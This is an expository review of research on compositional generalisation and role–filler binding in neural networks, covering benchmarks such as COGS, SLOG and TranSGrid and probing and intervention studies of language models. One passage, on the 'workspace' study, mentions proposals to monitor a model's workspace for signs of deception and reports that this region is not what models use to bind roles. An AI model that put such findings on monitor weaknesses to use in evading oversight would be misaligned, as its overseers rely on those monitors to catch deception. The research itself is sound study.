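Some of the old symbols are redundant, because every variable begins with "x" and an underscore. Removing these raised a transformer's score from 74 to 92 per cent on names that had appeared only as subjects. They probably lowered the score because "x" follows a comma so often in the training formulas, 44,846 times compared with 4,279 for "Emma", the most common name. After writing a comma, a network is therefore very likely to write "x", even when a name belongs there.

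The numbers in COGS cause a more serious problem. They are word positions, so longer sentences need higher ones. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's vector for 48 is still random when it is tested. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples and renumbered them, which made the sequences longer without making any structure deeper. Networks trained with these extra examples handled deeper nesting far better than any published model had. Kim and Linzen had considered untrained numbers as an explanation and thought it minor, because only 0.5 per cent of the errors on deep sentences had the right structure with wrong numbers. In 90 per cent of the errors, the network had stopped too soon. But both kinds of error come from a lack of long sequences in training, and the extra examples remedy both.

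Performance on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" was harder to improve. In training, phrases like "on the table" follow objects, which come late in the sentence, so the numbers in that part of the formula are always fairly high. Wu and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the link between these phrases and high numbers. The scores are the percentages of correct answers when the phrase is attached to the subject.

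| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Move some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent" | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| Also insert "um" here and there | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Add phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| The same, with the label that COGS uses for "on the table" | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering was the main obstacle, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The last two changes put sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" into the training set, so the networks had seen subjects with a phrase attached before the test. Only the changes involving moved objects and "um"s kept the tested structure out of training, and they account for about 20 points.

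ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, replaces word positions with random numbers and accepts any consistent numbering in the answer. It also includes the longer examples, the moved objects and the "um"s. No case still has a score of zero, but ReCOGS is harder than COGS overall. A network can no longer copy the order of the words into the numbers, as it could in COGS, and has to keep track of which number belongs to which thing. On phrases attached to subjects, the LSTM averages 13.4 per cent and the transformer 4.5 per cent.

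A change of notation can also make the task too easy. Another group had rewritten COGS without variables, and models scored much higher on that version. But it represents "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`, which doesn't mark the two zebras as the same animal. The formula would equally fit a zebra that needs a different zebra to walk, so the rewriting had removed part of the binding problem that the benchmark was meant to test.

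### What a failure proves

A network may score 0 on a test because it lacks the ability being tested. It may also score 0 because it stopped training too early, lacks a usable vector for the number 48, or separates roles from fillers but then fails to use the separation. Concluding that the network lacks the ability therefore requires evidence that rules out these other causes, and there was no such evidence for the early COGS results.

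The test may also be unfair. If phrases like "on the table" follow only objects in the training data, a learner may reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Wu and colleagues point out that many languages treat subjects and objects differently. Kim and Linzen make a related point about verbs. People say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", so anyone learning English also has to learn where not to generalise. Marcus's test with even numbers may be unfair for the same reason.

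This objection applies to "The cake on the table burned", where the data fit two grammars, but it is much weaker for SCAN's length split. Knowing how to walk, how to jump and what "and" means is enough to determine what commands like "walk and jump" mean, however long they are.

A reviewer of *ReCOGS* worried that researchers might keep rewriting the formulas until the scores looked good. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but argue that, as long as the meanings stay the same, failures that persist through every rewriting probably reveal a deep limitation. By that standard, the small transformer's score of 4.5 per cent on ReCOGS is stronger evidence of such a limitation than its score of 0 on COGS.

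### More structures in SLOG

Three structural cases are few to draw conclusions from. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 17 more in the COGS format, again with 1,000 test sentences each. Six test deeper nesting, four move a phrase or clause from objects to subjects, six involve questions with words like "who", and one changes which role inside a relative clause is left open. These structures are demanding because a single filler can occupy two roles. For "The hedgehog that Emma saw slept", the output has to record both that Emma saw the hedgehog and that the hedgehog slept.

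For some time the strongest system was the AM-Parser, which has hand-written rules for combining meanings and scores 70.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), Wei reports 67.3 per cent for a system that learns all its rules of combination from data. It is a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly updates each position using nearby ones, and it has to pass its intermediate results through a limited set of discrete codes. This design pushes the network towards something like symbols, so the result is at least as consistent with the view that some structure has to be built in as with the view that training is enough.

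Other researchers changed the training instead. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained T5 further, on rearranging sentence structures, before training it on SLOG. Two versions of this extra training raised accuracy by 8 and 14 percentage points on clauses nested at least five deep in the middle of other clauses. These scores are for a notation without variables, so the warning about the zebras applies.

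*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports the largest effect. Increasing "type diversity", roughly the number of different ways the training sentences build each type of phrase, raised a transformer's score from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent on the one COGS case that the paper counts as properly structural. When subjects take many forms in training, the data no longer suggest that subjects are always simple, and they better support treating "the cake on the table" as just another subject. The paper also confirms that variable names and the order of symbols affect the scores. There is a limit to how much variety can be added, because some types of phrase in English can be built in only one or two ways.

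### How much systematicity the tests require

Vegner and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by Hadley's levels, which are based on how much the test sentences differ from the training data. The table shows the level they gave each benchmark and the scores of networks trained from scratch. Where there are two figures, the second is later.

| Test | Level required | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | Weak | 99.8 |
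| PCFG SET, new pairs | Weak | 72, then 96 |
| SCAN, length | At least quasi | 20.8 |
| PCFG SET, longer series | At least quasi | 50, then 85 |
| SCAN, "jump" | Strong, without embedding | 1.2, then 12.5 |
| COGS, lexical cases | Strong | 95 |
| COGS, structural cases | Strong | 0 |

The test of new pairs in PCFG SET counts as weak because each operation has probably appeared in most positions during training, even if never next to the other operation in the pair. Vegner and colleagues consider SLOG a convincing test of the strong level. They also cite a comparison by Sun and colleagues in which the same methods ranked differently on different benchmarks, which should not happen if the benchmarks all measured one ability.

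Scores mostly fall as the level rises, but the lexical cases of COGS are an exception. In these cases, which apply the hedgehog test, small transformers now usually interpret a word correctly in a new role after seeing it in a single sentence or only on its own.

Success on COGS is weaker evidence of systematicity than it seems. Hadley and Hayward wanted a significant fraction of the vocabulary to be missing from some position in training. COGS withholds only a few words and introduces them in 15 training examples, while other nouns appear freely as both subjects and objects. A network can therefore succeed by treating a withheld noun such as "hedgehog" like the many nouns it resembles, which Phillips would not count as systematicity.

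### Working out what to do

In SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS, the input contains everything the output must express, in some order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that such tasks leave out much of what people do when they combine familiar skills. Their benchmark, TranSGrid, gives the network a goal but no instructions.

The network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must write a series of actions that turns the first into the second. There are ten kinds of action, such as shifting a row, swapping two columns or rotating a two-by-two block. For example, if the boards differ only in the top row, which reads 1 2 3 4 5 6 on the first and 2 3 4 5 6 1 on the second, one correct answer is to shift that row left by one place. A program carries out the network's answer and accepts any series that produces the second board.

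The task becomes difficult when actions interfere with each other. If we shift a row left and a column up, then shift the row back right and the column back down, only three digits end up in new places, so it is hard to tell from the boards that four actions took place. Qi and colleagues defined 12 such patterns by hand and built them into many of the test items.

The researchers trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million pairs of boards, with solutions of one to nine actions. The largest has 88 million weights, far fewer than most current language models. It solved 79.6 per cent of a held-out test set generated by the same procedure as the training data, but only 55.3 per cent of TranSGrid and 15.8 per cent of its hardest third.

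Length affects all three figures. Both test sets contain solutions of up to 12 actions, so about a quarter of the items are longer than anything in training. A network that solved every item of familiar length and no others would get 75 per cent on the ordinary set, close to the largest network's score. In the hardest third (nine to twelve actions), about three quarters of the items exceed the training length. The middle third is a fairer comparison because its solutions have five to eight actions, well within the training range. The largest network solved 54.3 per cent of those items.

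Qi and colleagues made two easier variants to find out what made the task hard for the networks. In the "decoupled" variant, the actions affect separate parts of the board, so they cannot interfere with one another. The largest network's score rose from 55.3 to 78.4 per cent, nearly the level of the ordinary test. Interference was therefore the main source of difficulty. Qi and colleagues read this as a failure to learn how effects combine, but actions that don't overlap also leave clearer traces on the board, which makes it easier to work out which actions took place.

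The other variant, modelled on SCAN, gives the network every action of a known solution except the last, which it has to add. Qi and colleagues say that this too brings scores back to roughly the level of the ordinary test, but for the largest network this is true only when it is allowed eight answers. With eight answers, it solves 78.4 per cent of the items, compared with 80.2 per cent on the ordinary test, and with one answer it solves 65.3 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent. Having eight attempts also helps more when only one action is missing than when the whole series is. The evidence that finding the actions is a separate obstacle is therefore weaker than the evidence about interference.

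COGS removes particular word–role pairs from training, whereas TranSGrid contains kinds of action series that its designers arranged differently from those in the training data. The TranSGrid results show that a model can score excellently on ordinary held-out items and still fail often on other arrangements of the same ten actions. They do not show how a larger or pretrained model would perform.

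### Does the architecture matter?

If these failures came only from the data, different kinds of network should fail alike. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared seven architectures across 140 trained models. Each network reads a sentence and produces a vector describing the conditions under which the sentence is true, so the result does not depend on the notation of a logical form. The experiment extends one by Frank and colleagues (2009), using about 350 test sentences instead of about 80.

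On the easier tests, networks of similar capacity did about equally well. On the hardest test, LSTMs and a related type of recurrent network, both of which have gates, clearly outperformed transformers. A recurrent network without gates had no such advantage. Most architectures did better on the hardest test when the meanings included a separate vector for each individual the sentence is about, and the networks with gates improved most. On every type of test, sentences with more modifiers were harder.

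The LSTM's lead over the transformer for phrases attached to subjects in ReCOGS is consistent with this. But the advantage depends on the task. On the original COGS, which consists mostly of known words in new positions, Wu and colleagues' LSTM averaged 32 per cent and their transformer 81 per cent.

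## Whether hidden representations separate roles from fillers

A small transformer can usually interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog" even if "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in its training data. It may combine a vector for hedgehogs with a vector for the object role, or it may treat the word like the many other nouns it resembles. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the hidden vectors to find out which it did.

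Vegner and colleagues point out that even a test with no shortcuts would not show whether a network's vectors are systematic. If a network passed, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that they are, but that inference is in dispute, and a network that passed without systematic vectors would refute it.

### Reading a role off the vectors

The simplest way to look inside a network is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden vectors. To probe for roles, researchers might collect a network's vectors for "doctor" from many sentences, label each one by whether the doctor acts or is acted upon, and train the classifier to predict the label. If the classifier also works on sentences about other people, the vectors contain information about roles.

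The network may still not use that information. Hidden vectors are long and can retain traces of the input even if later layers don't use them. Vegner and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered properties that were irrelevant to the network's task or were just random noise in the data.

Even changing a network's answers does not establish whether its hidden representations separate roles from fillers. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Bag of Concepts?*, which studied the "workspace" of three language models with 12 to 27 billion weights. The workspace is a small part of the hidden vector that researchers can translate into words. Other researchers had proposed monitoring it for signs of deception. Such a monitor must distinguish roles, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model.

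A probe identified roles almost perfectly from the full hidden vector, but it did worse from the workspace alone than from a random part of the vector of the same size. In two of the three models, pushing the vectors along a "role" direction shifted answers about who had acted. If the push had altered the binding itself, its effect should have depended on the person's actual role in the sentence, but any such dependence was no greater than with control pushes. Removing the most active workspace directions damaged binding in only one of the three models. The workspace directions can therefore influence a model's answers about roles without being what the model uses to work out those roles.

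A probe can also be designed to represent roles and fillers separately. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built one for a network that processes games of Othello. The probe learns a role vector for each of the 64 squares, a filler vector for each of the three states a square can be in, and a map from the hidden vector to a matrix. Unbinding a square's role from this matrix gives the state of that square. Separate probes would need 192 unrelated directions, one for each square and state, so the success of this design suggests that the squares share a code. But the network may not use the information that the probe reads out.

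### Replacing the vectors

McCoy and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They try to build the network's vectors from roles and fillers, then check whether the network can work with the result. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to every filler in the input.
2. Fit a tensor product representation (TPR) to the network's vectors. The fitted vector is W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, where W is a table of weights that resizes the sum and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the fitted vectors are as close as possible to the real ones.
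3. Put the fitted vectors in place of the real ones and let the rest of the network produce its answer.

The score is the percentage of new inputs for which the whole answer is correct. The fit is trained only on the vectors, not on the answers, so a high score means it has captured the information the rest of the network uses.

### Reversing a list

The main worked example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, which all reversed every test list correctly, so the vector must record which letter was where. They then compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

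| Role scheme | Role of Q | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | First | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Fourth from last | Third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | First, with three letters after it | Second, with two after it | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between the start and M | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | Present | Present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder got at least 99.98 per cent of the lists right in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly. The bag of words, which ignores order, also did poorly, as expected if the vectors encode order.

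The failure of left-to-right roles is informative, because these roles are enough to identify any list. They also impose a strict condition on the vectors. If Q has the role "first" in both Q M Z and Q S, then

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z),

because subtracting Q S and adding V S just replaces Q with V in first place. A network that counts from the end breaks this rule. For such a network, Q is third from last in Q M Z but second from last in Q S, so the subtraction removes something that was never there. A TPR with the wrong roles therefore fits badly, and a good fit is real evidence about the vectors.

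Extra parameters don't explain the bidirectional scheme's success either, since the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and did worse. But a good fit doesn't show which roles the network uses. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in the two simpler schemes, so they can fit a network that uses either of those schemes.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four kinds of network, including transformers, on three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving letters from the two ends of the list. Bidirectional roles averaged at least 97.3 per cent in all 12 combinations. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the bag of words fitted much better. Networks seem to encode structure mainly when their task requires it.

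### Full stops in seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every word at every layer, so no single vector obviously stands for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the full stop, because that is the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They tested seven models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. For each, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector, then gave the decoder fitted TPRs instead.

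For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were right every time, whether they received the real vectors or TPRs with the roles subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, they were about as accurate with bidirectional TPRs as with the real vectors.

For more varied sentences, with passives and extra clauses, bidirectional roles fitted much better than grammatical ones, even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop's vector therefore seems to record mainly word order. That is enough to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", but working out who chases whom in "dogs are chased by cats" takes a further step.

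These sentences also produced the gap that limitivists cite. For GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96 per cent with fitted TPRs and 71 per cent with real vectors. The other models often showed large gaps too. Part of the gap may arise because DISCOVER computes each TPR from the sentence itself, so the TPR includes every word, even one that the model's own vector has partly lost. The 96 per cent figure measures how well the decoder reads TPRs, not how much of the sentence GPT-OSS retained.

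A more basic weakness of the full-stop experiments is that the decoders were new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To address this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS itself answer from fitted vectors. The examples below are simplified.

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
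| Running code | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

They replaced the vectors for the whole input at all 25 layers, except those for the fixed instructions and worked examples. In the best role scheme, each word's vector encodes that word and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the vector for "poet" includes "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own word did worse.

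This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because GPT-OSS could get the problem only from the fitted vectors. But McCoy and colleagues wrote the roles by hand, with a separate parsing program for each task. One arithmetic role amounts to "the second digit, negated, in an expression that has so far contained only a plus sign". The task of running code needed 3,771 roles. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary conversation, though Soulos and others showed in 2020 that a version of DISCOVER can find roles by itself in a small recurrent network.

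The tasks are also narrow, and a short symbolic program could solve each one perfectly. Symbolic structure is most likely to appear in tasks like these, so the results may not carry over to text whose meaning depends on context and general knowledge. The models were of moderate size, with at most 27 billion weights, and analysing GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. Outsiders can't apply the method to commercial models whose weights are secret.

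### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of role–filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without changing the others. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, McCoy and colleagues pass the fitted matrix products for "Z in third place" and "U in third place" through W, then subtract the first result from the network's own vector and add the second. This is a causal intervention because it tests whether editing the vector changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

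Researchers tried 31 kinds of intervention on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Some interventions changed a filler. For example, when an edit replaced 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answered −34 instead of −14. This kind of edit worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

Other interventions changed a role. In one task, GPT-OSS had to put a sentence such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject, in every vector that should contain it. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective in this task worked 98 per cent of the time, moving a phrase such as "near the lawyer" 89.2 per cent, and moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent. In McCoy and colleagues'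 example of moving a clause, GPT-OSS also changed a verb from singular to plural to match its new subject.

Editing only the moved word's own vector was usually enough to change a filler, but it worked much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and to spread information about structure over the words that follow.

The edits might have worked by changing only a word's position in the sentence. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

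- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

The matching edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time, and the edit for the other sentence at most 7 per cent. If only position mattered, each edit should have worked on both sentences. The result was less clear for sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit sometimes worked, including 61 per cent of the time in one condition. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore depend on grammatical structure and, to some extent, on position.

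Interventions overcome the main objection to probes because they change the model's behaviour in specific, predictable ways. But they don't show whether the model represents roles separately from fillers. Subtracting one pair and adding another would work just as well if "polite as subject adjective" and "polite as object adjective" had unrelated vectors. The pair learner in the hedgehog example represents pairs this way, and a TPR can do the same by giving every pair its own number.

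### Pairs withheld from the analysis

To distinguish the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when fitting the TPR. In the letter experiments, for example, the sequences used to fit DISCOVER never had A in first place, B in second or C in third. If the network builds its pairs from shared parts, DISCOVER can estimate the vector for "C in third place" from sequences with C in other places and other letters in third place. It cannot do this if each pair has an unrelated vector.

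They first tried this on two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed a TPR, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. An ordinary fit worked well on both, so the successes described so far could have come from either kind of network. When they withheld some pairs, the fit still worked on the TPR encoder but failed completely on the other.

The results need a baseline, because it is possible to guess some answers by elimination. Suppose a network copies the list A M C D Q W, and the fit has never seen A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. It can place M, Q and W. Even if it also knows that the other letters are A, C and D, it has to guess their order. The first empty place can take any of three letters, the second either of the remaining two, and the third only the last one, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Only one is right, so the chance of success is 1 in 6. With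 n withheld pairs there are n! orders, and the baseline is 1/n!:

| Withheld pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (%) | 100 | 50 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

A single withheld pair therefore proves nothing by this standard, while four or five make a demanding test.

Nearly all the networks passed. The small letter networks scored well above the baseline when several pairs were withheld, except for the ordinary transformer on the interleaving task. That transformer had scored 100 per cent in a preliminary run with two other withheld pairs, so it does not fail on every letter and position. The full-stop vectors of all seven language models passed at the middle layer, but some models' first-layer vectors did not.

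GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. In preliminary runs with two withheld pairs, the fit scored 94 per cent on syllogisms and 100 per cent on the code and language tasks, but 43 per cent on arithmetic, below the baseline of 50. This may be because there are only ten digits and three were missing from each position, so the fit had few examples to learn from. GPT-OSS may also encode numbers in a way that a TPR doesn't capture.

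Success often depended on penalising the fit for using more dimensions than it needed. Without the penalty, the fit can give every pair its own number, which doesn't help predict new pairs. In preliminary runs on three language models' representations of full stops, with five pairs withheld, accuracy was 0 per cent without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The failure on the encoder with random vectors shows that the penalty alone can't produce such a result if the network's pairs are unrelated.

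McCoy and colleagues withheld these pairs only from the analysis, not from the networks' training. The letter networks had been trained on lists with C in third place, and GPT-OSS had presumably been trained on many examples of the test nouns in all the tested roles. The vectors for these familiar pairs follow a common pattern, which is good evidence of representational systematicity. But training might have brought each pair into the pattern separately, so we cannot infer what vector a network would produce for a pair that was absent from its training.

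### Four methods and one formula

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use TPRs to explain why several existing methods of analysis work. One is the additive analogy, in which the difference between two vectors also holds between another pair. Suppose a network encodes the sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 as TPRs. If we subtract the first vector from the second, everything they share cancels, leaving

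W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂),

where f₅ and f₁ are the vectors for the numbers 5 and 1, and r₂ is the vector for second place. Subtracting 3 1 0 from 3 5 0 leaves exactly the same thing, so the analogy holds.

Zhang and McCoy derive a linear probe from unbinding. They take a hidden vector, approximately reverse W, unbind the role of interest and compare the result with each filler vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single probe that needs no training of its own. On sentence vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into vectors for searching, this calculated probe identified every subject correctly, compared with 99.8 per cent for a trained probe. On ModernBERT, the calculated probe identified 89.6 per cent and the trained probe 99.3 per cent.

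The same experiments show that a failed probe can also mislead. In one recurrent network that reversed number sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7 per cent of the time. Yet the network reversed every test sequence correctly, so it had encoded the number in a form that the probe could not decode.

Zhang and McCoy also derive sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few active features, and activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. For example, they calculated what the copied vector should be when the subject changed from "linguist" to "actor", and used that instead of the real one. Across three language models, the effects correlated almost perfectly with those of real patching.

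Much of this would also work if every pair had its own unrelated vector. In the analogy, "5 in second place" minus "1 in second place" is the same difference in both sequences, whatever the two vectors are. The derivations are therefore better evidence that hidden vectors are sums of pairs than that the pairs are made of shared parts. The TPRs also accounted for only 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in the three language models' vectors for full stops, perhaps because language models aren't trained specifically to represent sentences in these vectors.

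In their own test, Zhang and McCoy withheld one pair for each of the six positions in a number sequence. When they replaced the real vectors with fitted ones, the networks answered 94 per cent of the sequences correctly on average. The plain recurrent networks scored 100 per cent, and the lowest score was 82.3 per cent, from a gated network that copied sequences. But the test included any sequence with at least one withheld pair. If the numbers were random, nearly nine in ten test sequences had exactly one, and for those the elimination baseline is 100 per cent.

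They also tested three models that produce sentence vectors, withholding some nouns from the subject or object role. The fitted TPRs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the vectors, compared with 97 per cent for familiar pairs. Some of that success comes from the other words in each sentence, which were in familiar roles, and they did not use a decoder to check whether the vectors still encoded the right noun. The tests by McCoy and colleagues with four or five withheld pairs are therefore better evidence that networks build their pairs from shared parts.

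## How language models link names to their roles in a text

Suppose a language model reads "Ann has the key and Bob has the map. Who has the map?" The link between "Bob" and "map" must be in the hidden vectors that the model computes as it reads. It can't be in the model's weights, because the text has only just created it. DISCOVER can describe such vectors as sums of role–filler pairs, but it doesn't trace how a model makes the link or uses it to answer "Bob".

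### Binding vectors

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model gives the same marker to words that belong together. If a text says that Ann has the key and Bob has the map, "Ann" and "key" would share one marker, and "Bob" and "map" would share another. To answer who has the map, the model would find the marker on "map" and retrieve the name with the same marker.

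They tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They ran the model on two such texts and copied vectors from one run into the other. When they replaced the vector for "France" with the vector for another country, the model answered that Alice lived in that country's capital, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the vectors for both the name and the country in a pair, the model answered correctly for the new name and did not clearly favour any city for the old one.

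LLaMA models seem to link a name to a country without relying on how close together the two words are. These models add information about position inside the attention mechanism, so researchers can make a vector appear to be elsewhere in the text. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, and then of the two countries. The answers hardly changed, although they should have swapped if closeness created the link.

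The markers turned out to be vectors that the model adds to the words' own vectors:

vector("Thailand" in pair 2) = f(Thailand) + b₂.

Here f(Thailand) represents the country and b₂ is the marker. Each marker has one version for names and another for countries. Because every word keeps its own vector, adding the same marker to two words is enough to link them.

If the formula is right, subtracting any country's vector in pair 1 from its vector in pair 2 leaves b₂ − b₁. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should make the model swap the countries. The table shows the percentage of answers that still matched the original text, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

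| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the names' markers | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

This experiment gives causal evidence and varies the marker independently of the word. Unlike the edits that moved an adjective in GPT-OSS, it also shows that different pairs share a part. A single averaged difference works for all the countries, so the markers must be largely the same from word to word. But all the names and countries were familiar, and each had probably appeared in both the first and the second pair of many texts in the model's training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a word is new to a role.

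The markers also carry over between tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the markers in texts with three pairs, accuracy fell to about chance (one in three). Putting back markers estimated from the same task raised it to 88 per cent. Markers from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" raised it to 87 per cent, although these sentences list both names before either country. Markers from texts about people's favourite foods gave 80 per cent, and markers from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent.

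In both families studied, Pythia and LLaMA, the edits worked better in larger models, and every sufficiently large model used binding vectors. In a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, swapping markers also changed answers that required further reasoning, such as working out someone's favourite colour from the city they live in.

The one exception was a multiple-choice task in which a model had to track whether "A" stood for "positive" and "C" for "negative", or the reverse. The model stored the letter directly in the vectors at the end of the word, instead of giving the letter and the word a shared marker. Copying those vectors from a text with the opposite labels reversed nearly all its answers.

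### One item among twenty

Two or three pairs are easy to tell apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For "Who has the map?" they work as follows:

- **Positional:** "map" is in the second clause, so the model fetches the name from the second clause.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the clause that contains "map" and fetches the name from it.
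- **Direct pointer** (they call it "reflexive"): on reading "Bob has the map", the model stores a pointer to "Bob" in the vector for "map". The word "map" in the question picks up this pointer, and the model follows it.

The pointer is needed because attention in these models only runs backwards. When the model processes "Bob", it has not yet reached "map", so the vector for "Bob" can't contain what Bob has. A search for the name that goes with "map" would therefore find nothing. The question "What does Bob have?" is easier, because "map" comes after "Bob" and its vector can contain the owner.

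In normal text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the final vector, from which the model predicts its answer, from one text into another. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. These two texts follow their design:

1. Ann has the key, Bob has the map, Cal has the pen, Dee has the cup. Who has the cup?
2. Ann has the map, Cal has the key, Bob has the pen, Dee has the cup. Who has the key?

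Suppose we copy the final vector from text 2 into text 1. If the vector encodes "second clause", the model will answer "Bob". If it encodes "whoever has the key", the model will answer "Ann". If it points to Cal, the model will answer "Cal", and if the copying has no effect, the model will still answer "Dee".

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers from Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. Many other answers came from clauses near the right position, which suggests that the model located the clause only roughly. Where the positional mechanism was weak, the model relied more on the other two, mainly the pointer mechanism when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical mechanism when it came last. The same pattern appeared in nine models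 with 2 to 72 billion weights.

This explains why earlier studies with two or three pairs found that position was enough, since short lists have little or no middle. It is also compatible with binding vectors, because Feng and Steinhardt's markers may simply number the pairs. They changed where words appeared to stand in the text, but not whether a pair was first or second in the list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the score of each clause i:

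score(i) = w · N(i; p, σₚ²) + u_l · [i = l] + v_r · [i = r].

The clauses that the positional, lexical and pointer mechanisms select are p, l and r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σₚ is greatest when p is in the middle. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and pointer mechanisms each favour exactly one clause. The weights w, u and v come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that always chose clause p scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all clauses as equally likely.

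But these figures come from tests designed to make the mechanisms point to different clauses. When the positional mechanism and one of the other two pointed to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. Imprecise positional information in the middle of a list therefore need not cause mistakes.

Irrelevant text can weaken the signals that language models use to link names to roles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put irrelevant sentences between the clauses, up to a total of about 10,000 words and word pieces. The lexical mechanism lost influence, and information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list of clauses, except for the first clause. They suggest this might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

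These results also indicate that a model that misidentifies who has the map is more likely to name someone from a neighbouring clause than from a distant one. Experiments on binding vectors showed a similar pattern. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the markers of two pairs close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing between the two.

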